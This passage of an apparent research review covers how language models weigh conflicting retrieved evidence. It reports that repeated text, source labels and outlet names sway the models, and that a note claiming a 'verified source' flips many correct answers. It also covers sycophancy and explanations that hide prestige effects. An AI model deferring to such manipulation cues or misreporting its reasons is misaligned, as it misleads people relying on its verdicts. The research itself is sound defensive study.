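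Results are similar for more recent models when the documents do not conflict. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 2,391 questions with Wikipedia pages and changed only how the pages were written. In one comparison, the model saw either a single page containing the answer or five copies of that page. With five copies instead of one, accuracy barely changed for Qwen 3.5 9B (87.6% to 87.7%) and Llama 3.1 8B (84.0% to 84.4%), but it fell from 84.8% to 80.8% for Mistral Nemo. The copies add both length and repetition, so the experiment does not show which of them lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy.

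Shortening pages did little harm to accuracy as long as the shortened text still contained the answer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote summaries tailored to each question that averaged 1.7% of the original length. About 95% of the summaries of pages containing the answer still included it, and all four models' accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of their accuracy with full pages. A simpler method, which selected extracts by word overlap with the question, produced text about twice as long as the summaries. Only 53% of these extracts kept the answer, and accuracy fell by 14 to 22 points. The main risk for a verifier in shortening a page is therefore losing the relevant sentence.

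### Layout

Ross and colleagues also had models turn the pages into bulleted lists of facts, which changed the accuracy of each of the four models by at most 1.5 points. This suggests that layout has little effect on whether a model can find an answer, but it doesn't show whether layout can lead a model to favor one document over another.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, used citations to measure competition between documents. They had GPT-5.4 search the web to answer everyday questions and kept a record of each search. From these records they took 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact. A model rewrote one document in each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once as structured text with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. The two versions had to preserve the same facts, and their lengths differed by 1.5 words on average. GPT-5.4 then wrote its final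 answer again, with the rest of the record unchanged.

Prose versions received an average of 2.69 citations per answer, and structured versions received 0.50 more (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The total number of citations in the answer did not rise. The probability that the document was cited at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the true effect could be zero.

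Both documents in a pair agreed on the fact, so this experiment measures which one the model cites rather than how convincing each one is. The model might cite a tidy page more often and still reach the same verdict. The rewriting also changed some of the wording, so the difference can't be attributed to layout alone. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the exact words of the prose and only put each sentence on its own line of a list, the results were unstable. They also cite experiments by Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) on six models with two documents in the prompt, in which changing only the formatting had little effect on which source the model cited first.

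### Passages written by machines

Machine-written text is fluent, complete and on topic, so it combines several of these cues. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that language models strongly prefer it. For each question, they gave a model one passage that a language model had written for the question and one that a search system had taken from Wikipedia, in random order. They kept the average lengths of the two kinds of passage within 3% of each other and used only questions for which exactly one passage led the model to the correct answer.

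GPT-4 got 91.3% of the Natural Questions items right when the correct answer was in its own passage, but only 17.7% when it was in the Wikipedia passage. It had answered all of the questions in the second group correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone. The two groups together made up about 15% of the original questions, so these figures do not measure GPT-4's overall accuracy. Models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

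A model might favor its own passage because that passage is likely to agree with its stored knowledge. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions where the model's unaided answer matched neither passage. GPT-3.5 still followed its own passage in 67.8% of cases and the Wikipedia passage in 12.9%.

Relevance offers a better explanation. The machine-written passages shared more words with the question, and the preference tended to grow as that difference widened. Completeness mattered as well. The Wikipedia passages were pieces of about 100 words cut from longer articles, while the model had written each of its passages as a whole. To test this, the team had models write longer passages and then cut those too. They measured the preference as

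DiffGR = (g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that match the machine-written passage and r the share that match the Wikipedia one. A value of 0 means no preference and 1 means that the model always follows the machine-written passage. On Natural Questions, the cut lowered the value from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for Llama 2 13B, even when it fell at the end of a sentence. On another set of questions, GPT-3.5's value fell only from 0.64 to 0.58. Length and similarity to the question stayed nearly constant in this comparison. A verifier that splits web pages into short passages may therefore put them at a disadvantage against text that somebody wrote to fit the space.

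If relevance and completeness explain the preference, it should shrink when a model only paraphrases a human passage. Chen and colleagues found roughly that. When both passages contained the same correct answer, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to neutral between human text and their own paraphrases of it, with Llama 2 leaning slightly towards the human text. When the models instead wrote new passages from the question and its answer, GPT-3.5 preferred its own in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 did so in only 38% and 57%, so tailoring a passage to the question does not work on every model.

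The newer models in the experiment by Ross and colleagues did not generally benefit from machine paraphrase either. For three of the four, accuracy with paraphrased pages stayed within 1.2 points of accuracy with the originals, while Mistral Nemo gained up to 3.1 points. The experiment did not pair the paraphrased pages with competing human-written ones, so the result shows how usable the text is, not which page a model would believe if the two disagreed.

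Machine-written text may also have an advantage during retrieval, before it reaches the verifier. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier findings that dense retrievers rank it above human text with the same meaning. One hypothesis is that they treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to labelled training examples in which surface features of the text help to predict relevance, so the retriever learns to use them. The verifier could then receive more machine-written passages than human ones, even if it has no preference for them itself.

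## Named sources and repeated information

Most of the experiments on relevance and style hid who had published each document. A verifier that searches the web may have that information, and it may also receive the same text several times, because websites copy one another. Schuster and colleagues measured both effects. (Their lead author, Jakob Schuster, is a different researcher from Tal Schuster, who traced the lexical cues in FEVER.)

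### Invented sources for invented facts

A model's response to a real newspaper's name can reflect the paper's political leaning or anything else the model has read about it. If the facts are real, the model may also already know the answer. Schuster and colleagues therefore used fictional sources and facts. They took 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one attribute at a time, for example by moving a date of birth by up to a year. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Without source labels, the 13 open-weight models they tested chose the altered value 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, so neither version was much more plausible than the other.

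The invented sources were government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. None had a track record, so a model could respond only to the type of source.

Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity that differed in one row, a question about that row, and two answers marked A and B. The team ran every prompt in both orders, because many of the models strongly favoured one position. They then compared the probability of each answer with and without source labels:

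SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Here C is the prompt without labels, and C′ is the same prompt with a source named above each table. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% without labels. If this rises to 75% when table A is attributed to a government agency and table B to a social media account, the source preference is 15 points. Subtracting the unlabelled result removes any existing tendency to choose one of the two values. The average over all pairs measures how strongly a model favours one type of source over another.

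All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information marked "No source available". In the combined ranking, government sources came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts.

The ranking stayed the same when the team reworded the instructions or replaced A and B with 1 and 2. The preference for labelled over unlabelled information was less stable. When the team removed the words "No source available" and the instruction's mention of sources, the advantage of government and newspaper labels shrank, and labels naming individuals had mixed effects. Some of the original preference therefore probably came from the statement that the other table had no source.

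All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. To check that the models were not just responding to large numbers, the team presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. Personal characteristics had only weak effects, with most models slightly favouring women, older people and people with academic titles.

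This doesn't make the ranking a good guide to reliability, because a particular individual can know more than a particular newspaper. Hovland and Weiss's students, for example, presumably thought Oppenheimer knew more than Pravda. The labels were also the only reason to choose either answer in these prompts, so their effect was probably larger than it would be between two articles that each made an argument.

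Because a careful reader might decline to choose, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which is close to a verifier's "not enough evidence". Most models rarely used it. When the tables had source labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave it an average probability of 1.8%, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 45.8%. With this option available, 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking of sources.

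The team also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without presenting any conflicting facts. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour for 15 contrasts between sources, giving 195 cases across the 13 models. The stated preference agreed in direction with the behaviour and was significantly stronger in 139 cases, and the two were significantly opposed in 38. A model's stated preference is therefore an unreliable predictor of which sources it will follow.

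### Copies and independent sources

Agreement between sources is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, initially equally likely, and every source is right 70% of the time. If two independent sources give one answer and a third gives the other, the majority answer has a 70% chance of being right. If one of the two agreeing sources copied the other, that chance is 50%, because there are only two independent sources and they disagree.

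Schuster and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. They set one table from a government agency, the most preferred source type, against information from social media, the least preferred. In one version, two different accounts each supplied an identical table. In another, a single table had both accounts named in its heading. In the third, the same account supplied the same table twice. The figures below are the average change in source preference, in points, compared with one table from one account.

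| Social media information | One account | Two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Table shown once | 0 (baseline) | 6.17 |
| Table shown twice | 30.04 | 33.90 |

Showing the table a second time had a far larger effect than naming a second account, which had hardly any. All 13 models switched to the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same account. When one table named both accounts, the models still preferred the government's answer.

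A verifier should do the reverse. Four pages reprinting one press release would carry far more weight than they deserve, while a single article reporting that two agencies had reached the same conclusion would get little credit for the agreement. Most models also preferred a table shown twice without a source label to one shown once with a label. The preference for the repeated table was even stronger when neither table had a label, so source labels reduce the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to overcome it.

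Earlier, five copies of a Wikipedia page barely changed the accuracy of two of the models that Ross and colleagues tested, but those models had no opposing page to choose. Copies seem to matter more when the evidence conflicts, which is also when a verifier most needs to count sources correctly.

### Reducing the effect of copies

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy by instructing the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

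The team then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to ignore copies. They used a method called distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of another. Here the teacher was the original Gemma model, which stayed fixed, and the student was a copy of it with a small set of trainable parameters. The student learned to minimise

L = λ · KL( f_t(U) ‖ f_s(U) ) + (1 − λ) · KL( f_t(U) ‖ f_s(R) )

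where f_t and f_s are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student, U is a prompt with each table shown once, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher's ordinary behaviour. The second penalises the student if its answer to the prompt with a repeated table differs from the teacher's answer to the prompt without one. The team set λ to 0.2, which gave the second term most of the weight.

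They trained the student on newspapers and individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media accounts, so it had to generalize to new kinds of source. The results below, in points, are averages over seven training runs. The "after" figures also reflect an instruction to consider the sources' credibility.

| Government against | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
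|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled information | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Combining the training with the instruction cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. In the first, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. These figures do not show how much of the change came from the training and how much from the instruction.

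It is unclear how well the remedy would work elsewhere. The team trained only one model, with 4 billion parameters, on tables of invented facts, and the model had to choose an answer without reasoning or writing any text. As they acknowledge, deleting duplicate tables would have worked too. Duplicates are harder to find on the web, where a copied story may have a new headline and reworded sentences. Deleting everything that looks alike, regardless of source, could also remove reports from independent publishers that agree with each other.

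### Newspapers with a reputation

The name of a real source can influence a model through the source's reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same meaning but different named sources. The larger models had stronger preferences between sources, and they largely preferred the same ones.

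Some preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle. Some models also judged a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year.

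For news stories, Khan and colleagues asked models which one met higher journalistic standards. A publisher's name is relevant to that question, so using it is not necessarily a mistake. The question is also closer to grading an article than to deciding whether a claim is true.

The team next used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects reports from the political left, centre and right. A model received three articles on an event and had to choose one. When the team swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably with them. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and articles from a right-leaning perspective were chosen more often when they carried those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and in some cases it strengthened the preference.

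Outlet names also affect citations. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of articles about news events from 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and had GPT-4o write a question that both articles could answer. In a sample of 50 questions, human judges found the two articles equally relevant 94% of the time. Five models answered the questions with citations, seeing the articles in both orders. The team summarised the results as

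CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

where L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. Scores ranged from 4.97% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.64% for Qwen2.5 14B, with GPT-4o at 9.15%. A score of 10.64% sounds larger than it is, since it means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article.

Dai and colleagues removed and swapped the outlets' names and found that this tilt came mainly from the names rather than the content. The models could identify an outlet's political leaning almost perfectly from its name but did poorly from the text alone. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not help in the AllSides experiment, and here they made the tilt worse. The models may still have been responding to something other than politics, such as the outlets' reputations for accuracy.

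*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a similar pattern in fact-checking. ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN far more than Fox News or the *New York Post*. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, which took 99.4% of its citations from outside the ten outlets the researchers had selected. Citation counts cannot separate the effect of an outlet's name from the effect of its articles' content, so the experiments that swapped names are stronger evidence. Neither method shows whether a cited article changed the verdict.

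### Journals, authors and citation counts

Scientific papers have more detailed signs of authority than news articles. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these signs influence which paper a model recommends. The team wrote 250 research questions in computer science and gave eight models ten papers to choose from for each one. The titles and abstracts never changed. In one condition, the team swapped details such as authors, journals or conferences, and citation counts between high-prestige and low-prestige papers. In another, they gave a mid-ranking paper inflated details.

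The exchange changed 39.2% of recommendations and the inflated details changed 21.7%. The table breaks this down by model. Its last column shows how a mild instruction to ignore prestige, compared with a neutral one, altered the share of recommendations the exchange changed.

| Model | Changed after exchange | Changed after inflation | Effect of mild instruction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | +4.8 |
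| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 26.9% | 15.5% | +4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | −12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | −6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | +2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | −8.4 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of prestige. The models ran on default settings, which can give different answers to the same prompt, and the main experiment did not repeat unchanged prompts to measure this variation. Only 40.9% of the changes after the exchange moved towards a paper with higher apparent authority. Models also chose the papers with inflated details just 1.06 times as often as chance would predict.

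The kinds of paper the models chose are better evidence. Papers originally high in prestige received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details but 32.5% after the exchange, while the share for low-prestige papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random variation would change individual choices but would be unlikely to shift the totals this much in one direction.

An earlier pilot with three of the small models compared each cue's influence. The journal or conference had the most influence, followed by the authors' h-indexes, which measure how many well-cited papers a researcher has written. Citation counts mattered less, and the authors' institutions had almost no effect. The pilot did not include GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini, which may respond to these cues differently.

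Those three larger models changed their recommendations more often when they received the mild instruction. The increase was statistically significant for the group but not for any one of the models. Across all eight models, a stronger instruction to judge only the abstract reduced the share of recommendations that changed after the exchange from 44.2% to 31.4%.

That instruction changed the models' explanations much more than their recommendations. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell by about three quarters, from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of changed recommendations fell by less than a third. Someone who checked only the explanations would think the instruction had nearly solved the problem. Part of this gap could again be random variation, which an instruction about prestige would not remove.

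### When the agent does its own searching

The researchers chose the documents in all these experiments, but an agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, writes its own search query and picks from what it finds. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 agents on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 favoured some websites and avoided others. For example, all of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer.

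These preferences often outweighed how well a result matched the requirements. Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one of them. The agent typically chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from an avoided website. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about either website.

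The website's name cannot explain the whole difference, because some sites may write clearer descriptions. Hiding the names weakened the preferences. A more direct test swapped the names between two results that met the same requirements. Products were 19 to 65 points more likely to be chosen under the favoured name, depending on the model. The effect was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels.

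Khan and colleagues looked for an origin of such preferences in ten collections of training text. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts did not match the models' rankings. Song and colleagues instead tried to create a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products and labelled the products with invented shops. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models went on to choose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. With an even split, they chose it about half the time. Training on an even split also removed most of the models' existing preference for Amazon over three rivals. The experiment shows that uneven training examples can create a preference, but it does not show that the preferences for Walmart or Booking.com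 arose this way.

The agents relied on names more when the text left something out. Some requests specified a price that the product descriptions did not give, and agents justified choosing a favoured shop by reasoning that it is usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both descriptions, the favoured shop's share fell by 3 to 28 points in all five models they tested. A verifier that receives only an excerpt of an article may similarly rely more on the publisher's name. Telling the models that a shop's web address had no bearing on its prices had almost no effect. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption about the source with another.

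## Claims that a source is verified or expert

Unlike a newspaper's name, which carries a reputation, a phrase such as "according to the verified source" claims authority without naming anyone. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, measured how often such a phrase makes a model abandon a correct answer.

### One note, eight models

Kumar and Chopra gave each model trivia questions in three forms: one with no note, one with a note above the question that attributed the correct answer to a verified source, and one with the same note endorsing a plausible wrong answer on the same topic. They had the models reply in a short sentence because they suspected that models recognise multiple-choice tests and behave differently in them. But the prompt still listed the right and wrong answers as options, so the models were choosing between two answers rather than answering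 an open question.

A matched flip occurs when a model answers correctly without a note but gives the endorsed wrong answer with one. For example, Qwen3.5 answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but answered Saturn when given a note endorsing Saturn. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of questions the model answered correctly without a note. Gemma-4 answered 757 questions correctly and flipped on 476 of them, a rate of 62.9%.

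| Model | Wrong without a note | Wrong with the misleading note | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 18.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 53.2% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 10.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

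In seven of the eight models, one note flipped 45% to 88% of the initially correct answers. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, made no more errors with the note than without it. The scoring program could not parse about 23% of Gemini's replies, but this share was the same with and without the note, so unparsed replies are unlikely to explain why Gemini differed.

Not all of the flips show that a note overrode a model's knowledge. OLMo-3.1 was wrong 53.2% of the time without a note, no better than guessing between two options, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. Flips by Gemma-4, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 are better evidence, because these models were right at least 90% of the time without a note.

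A model could reasonably follow the note if the source were reliable enough. Suppose the model is 90% sure of its answer, and verified sources are right 95% of the time. If such a source endorses the only other option, the chance that the source is right is (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 68%. But anyone can call a source "verified", so the word does not establish that the source is right 95% of the time.

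### Stronger and weaker wording

Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note for the five open models. In all five, a hedged suggestion produced the fewest flips and one citing a verified source produced the most, although the wordings in between did not always fall in order. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged note, 21% after an assertive one, 66% after a weak reference to a verified source and 67% after a more authoritative one. Most of the increase therefore came with the claim of verification.

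One question, about the French kings Louis IV and Louis V, shows the same threshold. Qwen3.5 correctly placed them in the 10th century and kept that answer when a note stated that the answer was the 11th century, when the note said one source suggested it, and when the note said it was "strongly suggested". The model changed its answer only when the note cited a verified source.

In the paper's list of prompts, the hedged and assertive notes give the answer as X, "not Y", where Y is the correct answer, while the verified-source note mentions only X. This difference may have exaggerated the gradient, since repeating the correct answer may be part of the reason the weaker notes misled the models less.

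### Sources and users

Language models also tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy, and developers increasingly train models against it. Kumar and Chopra compared the note with a user who claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of wrong answers on 1,024 questions.

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
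|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4 | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models distinguished less between the two. The user's effect was 85% as large as the source's for Qwen3.5 and 75% for OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 would pass a test of whether they give in to users, but both often follow a misleading source. A fact-checking model encounters most false claims in documents, so a good score for resisting users is weak evidence of how it will handle those claims.

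The two prompts differed in position and wording as well as speaker. The note came before the question and stated its answer flatly, while the user spoke after the question and sounded less certain. In a stricter comparison on three models, the prompt identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted an identical claim. The gap between source and user was 20.1 points for Qwen3.5, 50.0 for GPT-OSS and 34.0 for OLMo-3.1, compared with 34.8, 86.5 and 58.8 for a more loosely matched pair of notes. Wording therefore explains part of the gap, but much of it remained. The gap shrank by 42% in all three models, which is surprisingly uniform for models from different developers.

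### Students, residents and physicians

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested credentials more specific than "verified", using multiple-choice questions on mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, 11 models saw a line saying that a person of a given rank thought the answer was, say, B. The table shows how this line changed two models' accuracy, in percentage points, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

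| Endorser | DeepSeek-R1 8B, right answer endorsed | DeepSeek-R1 8B, wrong answer endorsed | Qwen2.5 14B, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | +18.1 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +15.2 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +9.4 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | −6.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 were both more likely to follow an endorsement when the endorser had a higher rank. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, and Qwen2.5's rose when the student endorsed a wrong one. The models may have treated a beginner's opinion as a reason to choose another answer, or any extra line may have changed how they handled the question. Comparing ranks with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the question without an endorsement.

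Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. Their method is a poor test of this, because they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models reason first.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports a similar gradient in three small models, using the same four medical ranks and the same wrong answer for each. Gemma-2 changed 68 correct answers when the wrong answer was attributed to a first-year student, 117 when it was attributed to a third-year student and 291 for a chief resident. Attribution to a physician had the largest effect in all three models. When the models reasoned step by step, some justified the physician's answer. Qwen3, for instance, had correctly linked an infant's caramel-like odour to maple syrup urine disease, but after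 the hint it linked the odour to a different disorder.

Keyu Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found almost no effect of expertise. They tested seven models on exam questions preceded by a user's wrong opinion. When the user didn't mention expertise, the models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Each model's agreement rate varied by at most 4.4 points between users who described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. Joswin and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the descriptions in the earlier study conveyed skill rather than a recognised rank, often concerned a different subject from the question, and were claims users made about themselves.

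The last reason fits the weak effect of self-declared experts on GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. But Keyu Wang and colleagues also found that models agreed with an opinion 13.6 points more often, on average, when it began with "I believe" than when it was attributed to someone else, so the first person does not always weaken a claim. The models they tested were older and smaller, and several had little or no training as assistants.

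*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that all five models it tested deferred markedly more to several authorities than to one. Such deference may begin before assistant training. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo studied groups of models that pass messages to one another and found that models without assistant training gave up correct answers in the same pattern as the trained versions. Assistant training partly reduced the problem.

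### Finding a direction and adding it

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If a verified-source note consistently shifts these numbers in one way, researchers can calculate that shift, which they call a direction, and then add it or remove it. Kumar and Chopra calculated an authority direction for each open model:

v = [ (μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N) ] / ‖ (μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N) ‖

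Here μ_N, μ_C and μ_W are the average activations without a note, with a note endorsing the correct answer, and with a note endorsing the wrong one. Including both kinds of note keeps the direction from just representing wrong answers. Dividing by the length of the sum gives the direction a length of 1. The formula compares prompts with and without notes, so the direction reflects the presence of an endorsement as well as its authority.

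The team then added the direction to prompts that had no note. At the most effective settings, this flipped 58.8% of correct answers for OLMo-3.1, 32.7% for GPT-OSS, 19.0% for OLMo-2 and 16.1% for Qwen3.5. Because the prompt had only two options, anything that disrupted the right answer could produce the wrong one, so the team also tried adding random directions, which changed the results by no more than 2 points. For Gemma-4, the direction flipped 10.6% of correct answers in one run and 1.7% when the team repeated it.

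### Removing a direction

To remove a direction, the team subtracted the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

where h is the original list of activations and α sets the strength. With α = 1, h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the product h · v is 3 and the result is (0, 4).

The test used one direction fitted to misleading notes from a source and another fitted to misleading claims from a user. The table shows how much removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

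| Model | Direction removed | After a misleading source | After a misleading user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction reduced deference to sources by roughly 65 to 80 points in these three model families, while removing the user direction had little effect on it. The two directions are most clearly separate in GPT-OSS. In OLMo-3.1 the separation is one-sided, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

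As a control, the team removed a direction associated with the model's ordinary assistant persona. This hardly affected the three models above, but it reduced OLMo-2's deference to sources by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. The OLMo-2 result is therefore not evidence that the source direction has an effect of its own. For Gemma-4, no fitted direction gave reliable control. Its authority direction seems to reflect whether a note is present but not determine whether the model follows it.

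The source and user directions are also nearly parallel, which makes their different effects surprising. In GPT-OSS, their cosine similarity is 0.995, where 1 would mean identical directions. Subtracting the part of one that lies along the other leaves only about a tenth of its length. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents endorsement of any kind and the small remainder distinguishes sources from users, but they did not isolate the two parts.

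They did isolate the difference between the cues in another way. They measured the average shift s that a source produces and the average shift u that a user produces, then removed what the two have in common:

m = (s + u) / 2,  d = (s − u) − proj_m(s − u),  v = d / ‖d‖

The term proj_m(s − u) is the part of the difference s − u that lies along the shared shift m. In the test with identical claims, pushing the activations from source towards user along this new direction closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two, with the prompt unchanged. Pushing the other way made the models follow users more. The team fixed the settings before testing them on 512 new questions, so this evidence is stronger than results that report the best of many settings.

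Removing the authority direction is also a possible remedy. It reduced wrong answers after a misleading note from 42.7% to 5.2% for Qwen3.5, but only from 59.9% to 44.0% for GPT-OSS and from 83.4% to 64.0% for OLMo-3.1. Some apparent recoveries were incomplete. In one, OLMo-3.1 still gave Barack Obama's birth year as 1959 and then added the correct year, 1961, and the scoring program counted the answer as correct.

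Kumar and Chopra checked for side effects with 300 exam questions and 200 mathematics problems per model. Accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +0.5 points, and no change was statistically significant. With samples this small, the true losses could be as large as 6 to 14 points. They did not test whether the altered models still benefit from correct sources. That test matters more for a verifier, because a model that ignores all its evidence would also resist misleading notes.

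### From a note to a retrieved document

Unlike the documents a verifier reads, a bare note contains no argument. It also sits beside the question, so a model might reasonably assume that whoever wrote the prompt had checked the source. Kumar and Chopra therefore placed the same endorsement in a block presented as a retrieved document. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each format and how many percentage points it changed after the source direction was removed.

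| Model | Wrong with note | Wrong with document | Change after removal, note | Change after removal, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 84.9% | 41.0% | −69.5 | −31.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 98.4% | 70.3% | −62.1 | −27.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 89.1% | 56.5% | −57.2 | −22.5 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 82.7% | 64.0% | −65.8 | −29.8 |

Moving the endorsement into a document lowered the share of wrong answers by 19 to 44 percentage points, so the headline flip rates probably overstate how often the phrase would change answers if it appeared on a web page. The effect of removing the source direction also fell by about half. The models still gave the wrong answer in 41% to 70% of cases, including any they would have gotten wrong without the endorsement.

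Even this block was far from a realistic set of search results, because it contained a single endorsement and no opposing document, and no search system had to find it. Nobody has yet measured how the phrase "verified source" affects the persuasiveness of a full article when it competes with another, the way the edited paragraphs did in ConflictingQA.

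## Position in the prompt

Moving a document within the prompt can change a verdict in two ways. A model may fail to use a relevant passage because it is buried among many others. Or it may use two conflicting passages but favour one because it comes first or last. Researchers often call both "position bias", but a model can have one weakness without the other.

An experimenter can test whether a model overlooks buried evidence by placing one passage with the answer among others without it, moving only that passage, and comparing accuracy at each position. To test for an order preference, the experimenter gives the model two passages that support opposite answers, swaps them, and counts how many answers change. With only two short passages, neither can be overlooked because it is in the middle.

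### One passage among many

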